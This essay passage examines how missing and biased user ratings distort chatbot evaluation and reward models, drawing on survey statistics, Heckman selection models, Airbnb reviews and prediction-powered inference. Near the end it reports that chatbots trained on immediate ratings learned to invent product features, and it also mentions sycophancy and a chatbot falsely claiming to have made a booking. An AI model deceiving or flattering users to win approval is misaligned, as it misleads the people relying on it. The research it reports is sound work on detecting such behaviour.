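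Knowing why some ratings are missing can also help. In a study of HIV in Malawi, *Using Missing Types to Improve Partial Identification* (2016) assumes that the loss of results through careless data collection, or because people had moved away, was unrelated to infection, so only the other missing results need worst-case assumptions. A chatbot company could do the same if a fault had hidden the rating buttons from some users at random. But most users who leave an answer unrated probably could have rated it, so the range would barely shrink.

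### How wrong would the assumption have to be?

A sensitivity analysis asks how the conclusion changes as an unverifiable assumption changes. The earlier estimates for Claude were an example, since they varied with k, the number of times as readily dissatisfied users rate as satisfied ones. The same formula can be written in terms of odds:

p / (1 − p) = k × (thumbs up / thumbs down).

A developer can also start from a target and calculate what k would have to be to meet it. For at least 70% of users to be satisfied with the chatbot in the example, k must be at least 2.9. The developer then has to judge whether k is plausibly that high, which is easier than guessing its exact value.

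The same method works for comparisons. Suppose a new version gets 900 thumbs up and 900 thumbs down from the same number of answers as the old version. It looks better, and it is better unless k fell by at least 20% between the two versions. A more apologetic tone could conceivably cause such a fall by discouraging complaints. The fall would be harder to explain if the only change was a faster server.

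### Changing who rates without changing satisfaction

Economists met this problem when they studied women's wages, which they could observe only for women who worked. Heckman (1977), in *Sample Selection Bias As a Specification Error*, a working paper that became a journal article in 1979, proposed modelling both the wage and the decision to work. If the unobserved influences on the two follow a joint bell curve, the average wage among working women with characteristics x is

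xβ + c × λ(Z), where λ(Z) = φ(Z) / [1 − Φ(Z)].

Here xβ is the average wage that all women with those characteristics could earn, and c measures how closely the unobserved influences on wages and on work are related. φ is the height of the standard bell curve at a point, Φ is the area under the curve to the left of that point, and 1 − Φ(Z) is the probability that a woman works. Heckman first estimated this probability from characteristics such as education and young children, then calculated λ and added it to the wage regression. Among 1,735 married women, 812 of whom had worked in 1966, he found that selection distorted estimates of working hours but had little effect on estimates of hourly wages.

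A variant of the model handles thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings by giving each user two hidden scores. The user is satisfied if the first score passes a threshold, and leaves a rating if the second does. A negative correlation ρ between the scores means that dissatisfied users are more likely to rate.

If the same features predict both scores, the correction depends entirely on the curvature of λ. When ratings are rare, λ is almost a straight line. Its slope rises only from about 0.89 to 0.93 as the rating rate falls from 1.8% to 0.13%, so a regression can hardly separate the effect of selection from the features' ordinary effects.

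The model therefore needs a variable that affects who responds but not the outcome. *Using interviewer random effects to remove selection bias from HIV prevalence estimates* uses the interviewer's identity, since some interviewers persuade more people to take a test than others do, but interviewers are unlikely to affect who has HIV. *A Nonresponse Bias Correction using Nonrandom Followup* (2024) gives randomly assigned payments for answering a survey as another example.

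*Accounting for non-response bias using participation incentives and survey design* uses a food voucher, offered as an incentive to participate, to correct for non-response in HIV testing. Among the women who took the test, 27% had the virus, and filling in the missing results from observed characteristics raised the estimate only to 28%. A selection model that used the voucher gave 33%, with a 95% interval from 23% to 42%. When the researchers replaced the model's bell curve with another distribution, the estimate rose to 39%, a change as large as the original correction from 27% to 33%.

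A chatbot company could show a larger thumbs button to randomly chosen users. Suppose 80% of users are satisfied, and the larger button raises the rating rate from 1% to 3% among satisfied users and from 5% to 8% among dissatisfied ones. For every 100,000 answers, the larger button collects 2,400 thumbs up and 1,600 thumbs down, so 60% of its ratings are positive, compared with 44% for the ordinary button. Because the company assigned the buttons at random, both groups are equally satisfied, so the difference shows that satisfaction affects who rates.

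However, the test can miss selection. If the larger button had doubled both rates, the share would have stayed at 44%. Even when the test detects selection, it doesn't give the true level of satisfaction, because the two buttons provide only four counts and there are five unknowns: p and two rating propensities for each button.

Combining the worst-case ranges for different groups can help if the groups have the same average outcome. In Manski's example, the patients of three doctors have survival rates somewhere between 40% and 70%, 20% and 60%, and 50% and 100%. If the true rate is the same for all three, it must lie between 50% and 60%. For the two buttons, the same step narrows the range only to between 2.4% and 98.4%. Heckman's model gives the developer a single answer because it replaces the four propensities with one threshold per button and a single correlation ρ, which leaves four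 unknowns for four counts. That answer depends on the assumption of a bell curve.

The button's design must also not affect how satisfied users are or how honestly they rate. A slightly larger thumb icon would probably meet this condition, but a flashing one might irritate users or make some of them tap it just to stop the flashing.

### A test against Norwegian records

Researchers can rarely check such corrections against the truth. Dutz, Huitfeldt and colleagues could do so in *Selection in Surveys* (2021), for a survey about work during the COVID-19 lockdown. Statistics Norway invited a random sample of adults, randomly varied the payments it offered them, and linked everyone, including those who didn't respond, to administrative records.

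Participants differed substantially from nonparticipants, and adjusting for many observed characteristics removed little of the difference. Some common weighting methods made it worse. Higher payments brought in more people, but the additional participants were even less like the nonparticipants, so the bias grew.

Dutz and colleagues then tried methods that allow for unobserved differences, including worst-case bounds and selection models. Some gave ranges that contained the truth but were very wide, and others gave wrong answers. Even assumptions that seemed weak sometimes led to severe errors.

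The researchers traced the failure to two kinds of nonparticipant. Some had seen the invitation and declined because the payment was too low, while others had never seen it. The two groups differed from participants in opposite directions, and a model that assigns each person a single willingness to respond can't represent that. A new model that used both the payments and the timing of reminder emails gave estimates closer to the truth.

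Chatbot users may divide in a similar way. A larger rating button mainly reaches people who hadn't noticed the old one, while a reward would persuade people who had noticed it but couldn't be bothered to rate. A developer who varied only the button's size would learn little about the second group.

### Supplying the missing information

Morandi and Viswanathan of Cisco tried to solve the problem with prior knowledge of how users rate. They tested this in the simulation described earlier, in which GPT-4's scores served as the truth. Of 20,000 answers from the UltraFeedback dataset, they kept the 10,232 that their software could sort into 18 topics. Simulated users rated 16.7% of these, a far higher share than real users rate.

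The researchers hid the scores and compared several ways of estimating the share of satisfactory answers, which was 62%:

| Method | Assumption about who rates | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw average | Satisfaction and topic make no difference | 26% | – |
| Inverse propensity weighting | Satisfaction makes no difference within a topic | 38% | – |
| Basic Bayesian model | Satisfaction makes no difference within a topic | 36% | 33–40% |
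| Shared rates | Satisfaction matters equally in every topic | 85% | 83–86% |
| Separate rates, weak priors | Satisfaction matters differently in each topic | 30% | 14–53% |
| Separate rates, informed priors | The same, with prior knowledge of the rates | 55% | 38–72% |

A prior is a probability distribution that describes what the analyst believes before seeing the data. The informed priors give satisfied users about a 7% chance of leaving a rating and make dissatisfied users about 2.5 times as likely to leave one. These priors are fairly loose, with one standard deviation covering about 4% to 11% for the satisfied users' chance and 1.4 to 4.6 for the ratio. The researchers gave the model no informed prior on answer quality.

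The informed model's interval contained the true value in all 50 repeated simulations, and the basic model's interval in none. But the informed model's interval was typically 40 points wide, too wide to distinguish a poor chatbot from a good one. The priors could also make the estimate less accurate than the raw average. When only the topic affected who rated, the informed model was off by 12.5 points and the raw average by 2.5.

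The basic and informed models predicted the clicks about equally well, although their estimates differed by 18 points. A developer couldn't have found the better model by comparing their predictions with the clicks, so Morandi and Viswanathan advise against choosing a correction by its predictive accuracy.

The prior for satisfied users was unusually well informed. In the simulation, their chance of rating an answer on each topic was drawn uniformly between 2% and 12%, which averages 7%. Simulated users gave a thumbs up to about 4.4% of all answers, and dividing 4.4% by 7% gives 62%, the true satisfaction rate. Anyone who knew the 7% could have recovered that rate without a model. If they had believed that satisfied users rate 10% of answers, they would have got 44%.

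### Can a developer read the propensities off a dashboard?

Morandi and Viswanathan say that a company can get this prior knowledge from an ordinary dashboard, with no labelled answers. A dashboard shows how many thumbs up and thumbs down arrive, but the ratio of clicks isn't the ratio of propensities:

thumbs down / thumbs up = (e₀ / e₁) × (1 − p) / p.

To get e₀/e₁ from the clicks, the developer has to know p, which is what the model is supposed to estimate. The paper later acknowledges this and suggests assuming that p is about 50%. Satisfied users' propensity to rate is then twice the thumbs-up rate, and e₀/e₁ equals the ratio of thumbs-down to thumbs-up clicks.

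They deny that this is circular, because the priors are wide and the implied propensities don't change too much if p is anywhere between 30% and 70%. For example, if thumbs down are twice as common as thumbs up, e₀/e₁ lies between 0.9 and 4.7. But the prior for e₁ is centred on twice the thumbs-up rate, and dividing the thumbs-up rate by that gives 50% whatever the dashboard shows. Claude's users give about four thumbs up for each thumbs down, and the chatbot in the opening example gets more thumbs down than up, yet the shortcut would centre the estimate on 50% for both. Wide priors allow other values, but we can't tell from the clicks which is right.

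The range from 30% to 70% also excludes the paper's leading example, a commercial chatbot whose quality was 34% by its raw ratings but supposedly 83% in reality. If p were 83% and thumbs down were twice as common as thumbs up, dissatisfied users would have to be almost ten times as likely to leave a rating as satisfied ones.

That example comes from the company's earlier publication, *Bias-Corrected Multi-Agent User Feedback Analysis System for LLM Performance Optimization* (Gupta and Morandi, 2025). The later paper describes the 83% as "recovered", which suggests that it came from a correction method rather than an independent check of the answers. If so, the example shows how far a correction can move an estimate, but not whether the correction was right.

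The method is more useful as a sensitivity analysis. Morandi and Viswanathan recommend varying the priors and comparing the results with a small set of answers that people have judged. They write that if the estimate changes drastically across plausible priors, the data contain too little information for any correction.

### When silence isn't a thumbs-down

A reward model needs a score for each kind of answer, so a corrected average isn't enough. The corrected reward model that Wang and colleagues tested uses a method called ImplicitRM. They designed it for signals such as hearts or copied text, with which users can show approval but not disapproval. Since a user can like an answer and do nothing, ImplicitRM divides users into four groups:

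| | Inclined to react | Not inclined to react |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied | Reaction | No reaction |
| Dissatisfied | No reaction | No reaction |

Only the first group is visible. For everyone else, ImplicitRM estimates how likely each group is, using one model of satisfaction (p̂) and another of the inclination to react (ê). The probability that a user who didn't react was satisfied is

p̂(1 − ê) / (1 − p̂ê).

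Suppose p̂ is 80%. If satisfied users react 90% of the time, a user who doesn't react has a 29% chance of being satisfied. If they react 10% of the time, the chance is 78%, and at 1% it is almost 80%, so silence barely changes the estimate. ImplicitRM trains the reward model on these probabilities, counting the silent user in the second case as 78% positive and 22% negative. It updates the model of reactions in the same way, then recalculates the groups and repeats.

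Wang and colleagues assume that, for a given prompt and answer, satisfaction is unrelated to the inclination to react. This matters less than it seems to, because a dissatisfied user leaves no reaction either way. The harder problem is that the log provides only the reaction rate, p × e₁, for each kind of answer, which is not enough to determine both p, the share of users who are satisfied, and e₁, the share of satisfied users who react. A rate of 0.8% could mean that 80% of users were satisfied and 1% of those reacted, or that 40% were satisfied and 2% of those reacted. Swapping the models of p and e₁ would fit the reactions equally well. The proof that the method is unbiased assumes that the estimated probabilities of the four groups are already correct.

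ImplicitRM nevertheless beat every competing method in the simulations described earlier. The best competitor on each of the three datasets explained 28%, 48% and 75% of the variation in users' true preferences, three to five points less than ImplicitRM. Several competitors also allow for satisfied users who stay silent, so much of the improvement over the usual approach seems to come from accounting for these users. Without the group of satisfied but silent users, ImplicitRM explained 68% of the variation on the third dataset, down from 79%.

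The reward model also produced safer chatbots. On two safety tests, StrongReject and WildGuardMix, a seven-billion-parameter model scored 0.97 and 0.88 after training with ImplicitRM, compared with 0.90 and 0.77 when a missing rating counted as negative.

The simulation was probably easier than real life. The method is meant for users who react to some kinds of answers more than others, but according to the paper's appendix, every answer that simulated users liked had the same chance of a reaction. Each answer was also either good or bad, with nothing in between. The reaction rate among clearly good answers therefore gives e₁, which makes it possible to solve for the rest.

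A developer could look for similar reference points in real traffic, such as arithmetic questions that the chatbot answered correctly. If nearly everyone who asked was satisfied, the share who pressed thumbs-up is close to e₁ for arithmetic. But users may feel less need to rate a correct sum than a good poem, so the figure might not apply to other requests.

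## Would asking a random sample of users work better?

Click logs can't show how satisfied users were if they left no rating, but a company can ask some of them. Its software might pick one in every thousand answers at random and show a question underneath, such as whether the answer helped. Users can still ignore the question, but the company now decides which answers to ask about, so someone who never notices the thumbs buttons is as likely to see the question as someone who presses them every day.

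Pollsters do much the same when they call random phone numbers. *Contemporary Polling and Nonignorable Nonresponse* (Bailey, 2024) calls this "random contact" because pollsters randomise whom they contact but not who responds.

Suppose 1,000 users see the question, 400 reply, and 300 of the replies (75%) are positive. The share of all 1,000 users who were satisfied could be anywhere from 30%, if everyone who ignored the question was dissatisfied, to 90%, if they were all satisfied. In the earlier example with voluntary clicks, the range was 0.8% to 99%. Asking at random narrows it from about 98 points to 60, but the developer still can't tell whether most users were satisfied.

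The higher reply rate also limits how strong selection can be. Dissatisfied users could have been at most three times as likely to reply as satisfied ones, whereas with the voluntary clicks, that ratio could have been more than 100. If the developer assumes that neither group was more than twice as likely to reply as the other, between 60% and 86% of users were satisfied.

### Pursuing a few of the silent users

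A company can narrow the range further by going back to some of the people who didn't reply. Thompson, Kaputa and Bechtel (2018), in *Strategies for subsampling nonrespondents for economic programs*, trace this practice to a 1946 paper by the statisticians Hansen and Hurwitz. In their design, which statisticians call two-phase sampling, researchers mail a cheap questionnaire to everyone in a sample and then send interviewers to a random subsample of those who didn't return it. The estimate is

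(n₁/n) ȳ₁ + (n₂/n) ȳ₂,

where n₁ of the n people in the sample replied at first and n₂ didn't, ȳ₁ is the average among the early replies, and ȳ₂ is the average among the people the researchers pursued.

In the example, the company could pick 100 of the 600 silent users at random and offer them money until they all answer. If 50 of them turn out to be satisfied, the estimate is 0.4 × 75% + 0.6 × 50% = 60%. Pooling the 500 replies would give 70%, because it would count each of the 100 sampled users only once, although each represents six silent users. Because the 100 are picked at random and all answer, they give an unbiased estimate for the whole silent group whatever the reason people ignored the question, even if it was dissatisfaction.

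This accuracy costs some precision. *Subsampling rules for item non response of an estimator* gives the variance as

σ²/n + W₂ (1 − θ) σ₂² / (θn),

where W₂ is the share of people who don't reply at first, θ is the fraction of them that researchers pursue, and σ² and σ₂² are the variances among everyone and among the silent group. With the numbers above, the margin of error is about 6 points, compared with 3 if all 1,000 users had replied to begin with.

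Large surveys still use this design. The American Community Survey tries mail and telephone before following up a subsample of the remaining households, according to the survey organisation NORC. *Subsampling for Non-Response Follow-Up in Social Surveys* (Mather, Boulet and Brennan, 2024) describes how the Canadian Social Survey limited its follow-up calls to a random subsample. Thompson and colleagues warn that staff who are free to choose whom to pursue may choose "quick wins", people much like those who have already replied. A chatbot company would make the same mistake if it sent reminders only to its most active users.

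The estimate is unbiased only if everyone in the subsample answers. If only 50 of the 100 users in the subsample reply, and 25 are satisfied, the worst-case range is 45% to 75%. That is half as wide as before the follow-up, but Thompson and colleagues still need to assume that the remaining answers are missing at random.

### Paying Airbnb guests for reviews

In *Do Incentives to Review Help the Market?*, Fradkin and Holtz (2022) analysed an experiment that Airbnb ran from 2014 to 2016 on about 655,000 homes with no reviews yet. If a guest hadn't written a review eight or nine days after leaving, Airbnb sent a reminder. For a randomly chosen half of the homes, the reminder also offered a $25 coupon for writing a review.

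The coupon raised the share of these guests who wrote a review from 24% to 37% and lowered the average rating from 4.48 to 4.41 stars. If the coupon didn't change what guests would have written anyway, the extra reviews averaged about 4.3 stars, and 49% of them had five stars, compared with 63% of the others. So the guests who needed a coupon to write a review had been somewhat less pleased. They hadn't rated earlier trips more harshly, so a stricter rating style doesn't seem to explain the difference.

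Most guests still didn't write a review. Even with the coupon offer, stays that led to a complaint were less likely to get a review, so many of the worst experiences were missing. The coupon also appealed mainly to people on a budget. A chatbot company that paid in free credits might similarly hear most from users who had run out of credits.

The coupon reduced selection error, but paying for reviews may also have made the ratings less accurate. Fradkin and Holtz found that paid reviews followed worse experiences than unpaid reviews with the same number of stars did.

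The extra reviews did little to improve the market. Homes in the coupon group got about 1% more bookings over the next four months, but the stays were shorter, and neither total nights nor revenue clearly changed. Guests who later stayed in these homes spent about 1% fewer nights on Airbnb over the following year, which suggests slightly worse matches. Fradkin and Holtz point out that most homes soon got a review anyway, and that Airbnb showed star ratings only after three reviews, rounded to the nearest half star. These reasons don't apply to a reward model, which can learn from every rating without rounding. But the remaining selection and the inflated ratings would still affect it.

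### Measuring selection by varying the effort

Bailey (2025), in *Countering Non-Ignorable Nonresponse in Survey Models with Randomized Response Instruments*, doubts that researchers can get everyone in a follow-up to answer, since even academic researchers with months to run a survey struggle to reach a 40% response rate. He proposes randomly varying how hard researchers try to get a reply and using the difference in replies to measure selection.

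Bailey tested this in 2019 on 3,573 members of an Ipsos survey panel. Half of them got questions about politics in the usual way, and 61% of that group answered a question about whether they would vote. The others could choose to discuss politics, sports, movies or health, and only 22% of them chose politics and answered the question. Among everyone who answered, 77% said they were absolutely certain to vote. Conventional weighting lowered this to 75%, but Bailey's method lowered it to about 57%, which is closer to typical midterm turnout.

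As in the earlier example with two thumbs buttons, random assignment gives both groups the same true average. To get an estimate, Bailey assumes that

log[e / (1 − e)] = γ₀ + γ_Z Z + γ_Y Y,

where e is the probability of a response, Z records which version a person got, and Y is the opinion itself. Opinion may affect who responds, but the change in effort must shift the log-odds of a response equally for people of every opinion. In the following invented example, a company shows some users a question once and others the same question with a reminder.

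| | Question only | Question and reminder |
|---|---|---|
| Users asked | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Positive replies | 140 | 350 |
| Negative replies | 100 | 200 |
| Positive share of replies | 58% | 64% |

Under Bailey's assumption, only a satisfaction rate of 70% fits these counts. In both groups, the odds of replying would then be twice as high for dissatisfied users as for satisfied users. But a rate of 60% fits the counts just as well if the reminder worked better on satisfied users, raising their reply rate from 23% to 58% and that of dissatisfied users from 25% to 50%. *Survey Statistics (2025)* reports the same objection from the statistician Sharon Lohr, who showed that several models of who responds can fit such data perfectly.

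Bailey accepts that a badly chosen treatment could make the estimate worse than conventional weighting. A chatbot company should therefore vary something neutral, such as the number of reminders, and avoid messages like "Tell us what went wrong", which would mostly attract complaints.

The treatment also has to change the response rate substantially. *Correcting nonignorable nonresponse bias in turnout estimation using callback data (2025)* considered using Bailey's method on a survey that had randomised an advance postcard, the study's title, the order of its questions and whether a payment was visible in the envelope. These features barely affected who responded, so the researchers used records of repeated contact attempts instead.

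Selection can also bias the results for one group without showing up overall. In the sample as a whole, Bailey found little sign that people's approval of Donald Trump affected whether they responded. But among white Midwesterners, his method estimated approval at 58%, while conventional weighting gave 43%. A company that tested for this bias only across its whole user base could miss it among, say, people who ask for medical advice.

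### The survey in Claude Code

Anthropic's coding assistant, Claude Code, sometimes asks "How is Claude doing this session?" According to Anthropic's *Data usage*, the company records only the rating, not the conversation. Claude Code may then ask separately whether Anthropic can look at the session, and if the user agrees, the company keeps the transcript for up to six months. Anthropic can't train its models on these ratings or transcripts, though it can train them on conversations that users rate with its thumbs buttons.

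Users can set the probability that the survey appears, from 0 to 1, which suggests that the software selects sessions at random. The documentation doesn't otherwise explain the selection. Users can also switch the survey off, and those most annoyed by such interruptions are presumably the most likely to do so, which would leave them underrepresented in the sample.

The ratings could still help Anthropic notice that users like a new version less than the old one. But a rating with no transcript can't show which answer went wrong, so it would be of little use for training a reward model even if the company allowed that.

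### Correcting an automated judge

Each question interrupts someone, so a company can ask about only a small fraction of its answers. A language model can judge all of them, but it makes mistakes. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses a small random sample of human ratings to correct the model's average. The estimate is

ȳ + λ (f̄_all − f̄_sample),

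where ȳ is the average human rating in the sample, and f̄_all and f̄_sample are the judge's averages for the large set of unsampled answers and for the sample. The term in brackets is zero on average because the sample is random. As with the doubly robust formula when researchers choose the subsample, the estimate therefore stays unbiased however bad the judge is.

With λ = 1, the formula takes the judge's average for the large set and adds the average difference in the sample between the human ratings and the judge's (human minus judge). *Local Prediction-Powered Inference (2024)* calls this correction the "rectifier". Suppose the judge approves of 85% of 100,000 answers. In a separate random sample of 1,000, it approves of 84%, but users were satisfied with only 76%. The judge's average in the sample is 8 points too high, so the corrected estimate for the large set is 77%.

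The judge improves precision only if it tends to agree with users about individual answers. Suppose it agrees with them on 84% of the sample, a correlation of about 0.52. The margin of error is 2.6 points without the judge, 2.4 with λ = 1 and 2.3 with the best λ (about 0.6). With the best λ, using the judge improves precision as much as collecting about 37% more replies. In general, if there are plenty of unsampled answers, a judge whose ratings have a correlation of ρ with users' ratings multiplies the effective number of replies by up to 1/(1 − ρ²). For a correlation of 0.9, that is about five times as many.

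*Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* lists a growing number of papers that use this approach to evaluate AI models. With users' ratings, nonresponse is again the problem. If 40% of users reply, the correction measures the judge's mistakes only on the answers those users rated. If the judge overrates those answers by 8 points but overrates the other users' answers by 20, the corrected figure will still be about 7 points too high. Paid annotators could rate the whole random sample, but they may misjudge what the user wanted.

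### Enough to train on, or only to audit?

A popular chatbot could collect a fairly large random sample. If it gives 100 million answers and the company asks users to rate one in a thousand, a 40% response rate would produce 40,000 ratings. OpenAI's contractors covered about 33,000 prompts for InstructGPT, though they ranked several answers to each.

Training needs more ratings than an audit because a reward model has to learn small differences between many kinds of answers. If 70% of users are satisfied, about 900 complete replies are enough to estimate that figure to within three points. If one kind of answer satisfies 80% of users and another satisfies 78%, it takes about 6,500 replies for each to tell them apart reliably. A company can ask more often about rare topics if it records the probability of asking and weights the replies accordingly, but this doesn't help with features it hasn't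 thought of.

Researchers have therefore tried training on many labels from an AI judge and using a few human labels to correct for the judge's errors. In *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026) use a smaller set of examples that people have also labelled to estimate the error that the AI labels cause, then subtract that estimate when training a chatbot. On sentiment, summarisation and dialogue tasks, the results came close to those from training on human labels alone. *DeDPO* (2026) reports that a similar correction for image generators matched or beat training on fully human-labelled data.

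There is a limit to what the judge's labels can add. Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, show that if the correction removes all of the judge's bias, some noise in each training step generally remains, in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of human labels. More labels from the judge can't reduce it. They therefore accept some of the judge's bias in return for less noise. With unlimited labels from the judge, the best weight on the human correction is

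a = B² / (B² + S/n),

where B is the size of the judge's bias and S is the noise in a human label that the judge can't predict. If B² equals S/n, the correction gets a weight of one half. With ten times as many human labels, it gets 91%.

Frankel and colleagues report better results than earlier methods when human labels are scarce, in experiments on models of up to three billion parameters. But they note that AI judges tend to favour long and sycophantic answers, so a developer who uses this method to avoid the biases of thumbs data could reintroduce sycophancy through the judge. The human labels in these experiments also didn't depend on whether satisfied or dissatisfied users chose to reply.

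A small random sample may be most useful for calibrating a reward model trained on thumbs. In the earlier example, selection lowered the log-odds of a thumbs-up by 1.6. The developer can't calculate this figure from the clicks alone, but can do so by comparing them with a random sample that shows the true satisfaction rate, and can then correct the reward model's score by adding 1.6. With 1,000 complete replies, the developer could estimate that dissatisfied users are between four and six times as likely as satisfied users to leave a rating. The developer can repeat the calculation for answers that apologise, refuse or ask a question, to find out whether the reward model favours some of them only because of who rates them.

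Keeping some replies from randomly sampled users out of training would also let developers check whether a rising reward score reflects more satisfied users. OpenAI's A/B test of the GPT-4o update couldn't serve as an independent check because it measured much the same approval that the company had trained the model to win. The held-out replies can't show whether the chatbot's answers are good for users, who may prefer a chatbot that takes their side.

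## Would a different question, or no question, give a better signal?

Even when a company asks a random sample of users, their replies can mislead if the question is poor. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons are a vague question, usually shown without any words, and users see them when they know least about how the answer will turn out. Developers could ask a more precise question, ask later, or ask nothing and read what the user types next.

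### What users can say with a thumb

Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024), in *Constraining Participation*, surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023. 76% had clicked thumbs up or thumbs down, 63% had said whether a regenerated answer was better or worse than the first, and 29% had written a comment. The researchers sought people who gave feedback, so the shares among ordinary users are surely far lower. About a third of the few who had done none of these hadn't known they could.

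Users couldn't change a rating once they had submitted it, so someone who learned the next day that an answer was false couldn't take back the thumbs-up. Asking ChatGPT the same question again wouldn't help much, because it would probably write a different answer.

People who wrote comments mostly wanted to improve the system's performance. Social and ethical concerns were the least common motive on the list, although users could raise them in the comment box and OpenAI had asked for reports of harm. Cooper and Zafiroglu blame the design of the interface. They may be right, but the survey covered early adopters, who may have cared more about bugs.

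By May 2024, ChatGPT showed a list of possible complaints after a thumbs-down. A list is easier to analyse than free text, but its layout can affect what people report.

### The form changes the model

Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Sensitivity*, asked 917 paid annotators to label 3,000 tweets as offensive, hateful, both or neither. Everyone saw the same definitions, but the researchers randomly assigned them to one of five layouts:

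| Layout | Offensive | Hateful |
|---|---|---|
| Both labels on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hateful first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| All tweets for hateful, then all for offensive | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All tweets for offensive, then all for hateful | 59.0% | 31.8% |

Kern and colleagues then trained five small language models, one on the labels from each layout, and tested them on labels from every layout. The model trained on one-screen labels was the least accurate at spotting offensive tweets, at 77% compared with 79% to 80% for the others. The differences are modest, but the tweets and definitions were the same in every layout.

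Annotators flagged the least content when they could tick both labels on one screen, and a list of complaints has a similar format. So an unticked "not factually correct" box is only weak evidence that the answer was correct.

The experiment varied layout and order but not wording. Kern and colleagues cite older survey research in which people answered differently depending on whether they were asked if the government should "forbid" or "allow" cigarette advertising. Wording affects answers to opinion questions more than answers to factual ones, which is one reason to ask "Did the code run?" rather than "Was this a good answer?"

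### Narrower questions, finer scales and forced choices

A question about a specific quality should also weaken the effects of mood and flattery, since the user can judge the answer by something other than how they feel. In the European survey experiments on acquiescence, direct questions worked better than statements to agree with.

However, a specific question helps only if the user knows the answer. In the experiments on advice about personal disputes, people gave approving replies higher general ratings and also had more trust in the adviser's competence, so asking about competence would have kept much of the bias. The simulated travellers whose chatbot lied about making a booking would have said that the booking had worked.

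A balanced scale has as many negative options as positive ones, usually around a neutral midpoint. It gives people with moderate opinions an option to choose and reduces noise. Suppose opinions follow a bell curve and 80% of users press thumbs-up. Each thumb would carry about half as much information about a small change in quality as an exact score. A rating on a five-point scale would carry about 90% as much if people used all five options equally often, so a developer would need nearly twice as many thumbs as five-point ratings to detect the same change. But people who review products on five-point scales mostly use the two ends, and a midpoint gives an indifferent user no reason to click at all.

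A forced choice between two answers cancels out the user's mood and generosity, as annotators' comparisons do, and users can't respond by simply saying yes. Flattery can still bias the choice when only one of the answers flatters the user.

ChatGPT's question about regenerated answers gives a biased comparison because users choose when to regenerate. If 70% of answers are satisfactory and users ask for a new one only after a bad one, the second answer will be better 70% of the time and never worse, even though the same model wrote both in the same way. A company can avoid this bias by deciding at random when to show two answers.

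Asking users to explain their ratings lets a developer discard ratings of the wrong thing, such as stars that eBay's shoppers may have given to the product rather than to the translation of its title. But fewer people will give a reason. Among Cooper and Zafiroglu's respondents who had ever used thumbs, 53% did so at least about half the times they used ChatGPT. Among those who had ever written a comment, 26% did so that often. People who had used AI tools before were also more likely to write comments, so comments over-represent technically minded users. People also can't report an influence they haven't noticed, such as flattery.

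### Calibrating strict and generous raters

Two users can mean different things by the same rating. *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research* (King, Murray and colleagues, 2004) addresses this with anchoring vignettes, short descriptions of imaginary people whom every respondent rates on the same scale they use for themselves.

Researchers asked people in China and Mexico how much say they had in getting the government to address issues that interested them, and had them rate imaginary people on the same question. Chinese respondents reported having more say, although Mexican voters had recently removed a party that had governed for about seventy years. But relative to the ratings each group gave the imaginary people, Mexicans placed themselves higher than Chinese respondents did.

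A chatbot company could ask users to rate two standard answers, one mediocre and one good:

| | User A | User B |
|---|---|---|
| Mediocre example | 3 | 1 |
| Good example | 5 | 3 |
| The user's own answer | 4 | 4 |

Both users gave their own answer a 4, but A placed it between the examples and B placed it above both. In the simplest version of the method, the analyst discards the raw rating and keeps only this position. With two examples there are five possible positions: below both, equal to the first, between them, equal to the second, and above both.

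The method assumes that everyone understands the examples the same way and that each person judges the examples by the same standard as the reply they received. It is meant to correct for lasting differences between raters, such as politeness or strictness. If users rate everything in one sitting, it should also remove the effect of a mood that shifts all their ratings equally. It does not correct for flattery, because a flattering reply raises users' ratings of that reply but not of the examples.

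Vignettes work poorly with thumbs-up/thumbs-down ratings. A user who gives a thumbs-up to both examples and to the answer to their own question shows only that they are easy to please. The company would need a finer scale, extra ratings from each person and records linking those ratings, which its privacy rules may not allow.

### Asking after the user has seen the result

None of these changes helps a user who can't yet tell whether the advice was good. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, argue that an immediate rating is really a prediction, and that the chatbot can influence it. In simplified form, the user's rating before and after seeing the result reflects

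before: Σₛ b(s | a) U(s, d), and after: Σₛ P(s) U(s, d),

where s is a possible state of the world, d is what the user decides to do, and U is how much that decision is worth to them. P(s) is the actual probability of each state, while b(s | a) is what the user believes after reading answer a. The chatbot can raise the first sum by making the user too optimistic, but it can raise the second only by leading the user to a better decision.

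Suppose a shopper needs 8K resolution, so buying a television is worth 1 if it has 8K and −1 if it doesn't. If the chatbot falsely says a television has 8K and the shopper is 90% convinced, buying it seems worth 0.8 when the shopper rates the conversation but is actually worth −1.

Liang and colleagues tested this with shopping assistants. The chatbot could see the prices and features of three products, and a customer, played by a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, had to ask about them before buying one or none. The customer model then chose the better of two conversations, either immediately or after learning how the purchase had turned out. The researchers trained smaller Llama models on 10,000 choices of each kind. With immediate feedback, satisfaction rose during training while the real value of the purchases fell below zero, and the chatbot learned to invent features. All the feedback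 came from forced choices, so that format alone didn't prevent the deception.

They then recruited 200 people to shop with one of two trained models. Participants rated the chatbot before and after learning whether their purchase met their assigned requirement, and buyers could return the product.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on feedback after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
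| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted buying | 64% | 23% |

In an A/B test that used immediate ratings, the two models would have looked about equally good. For the model trained on immediate feedback, these ratings had no significant correlation with the real value of people's decisions. Asking users for ratings later would have exposed the problem, even without any change to the training.

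The setting suited the method unusually well because participants learned a clear yes-or-no outcome within minutes, and the training feedback came from a language model, not from people. Delaying feedback also seems to help more with false claims than with flattery. On a separate benchmark, training with hindsight raised the score for avoiding made-up facts from 0.44 to 0.50, but lowered the sycophancy score only from 0.685 to 0.667. A person who wrongly believes they won an argument may never see a result that shows they were wrong.

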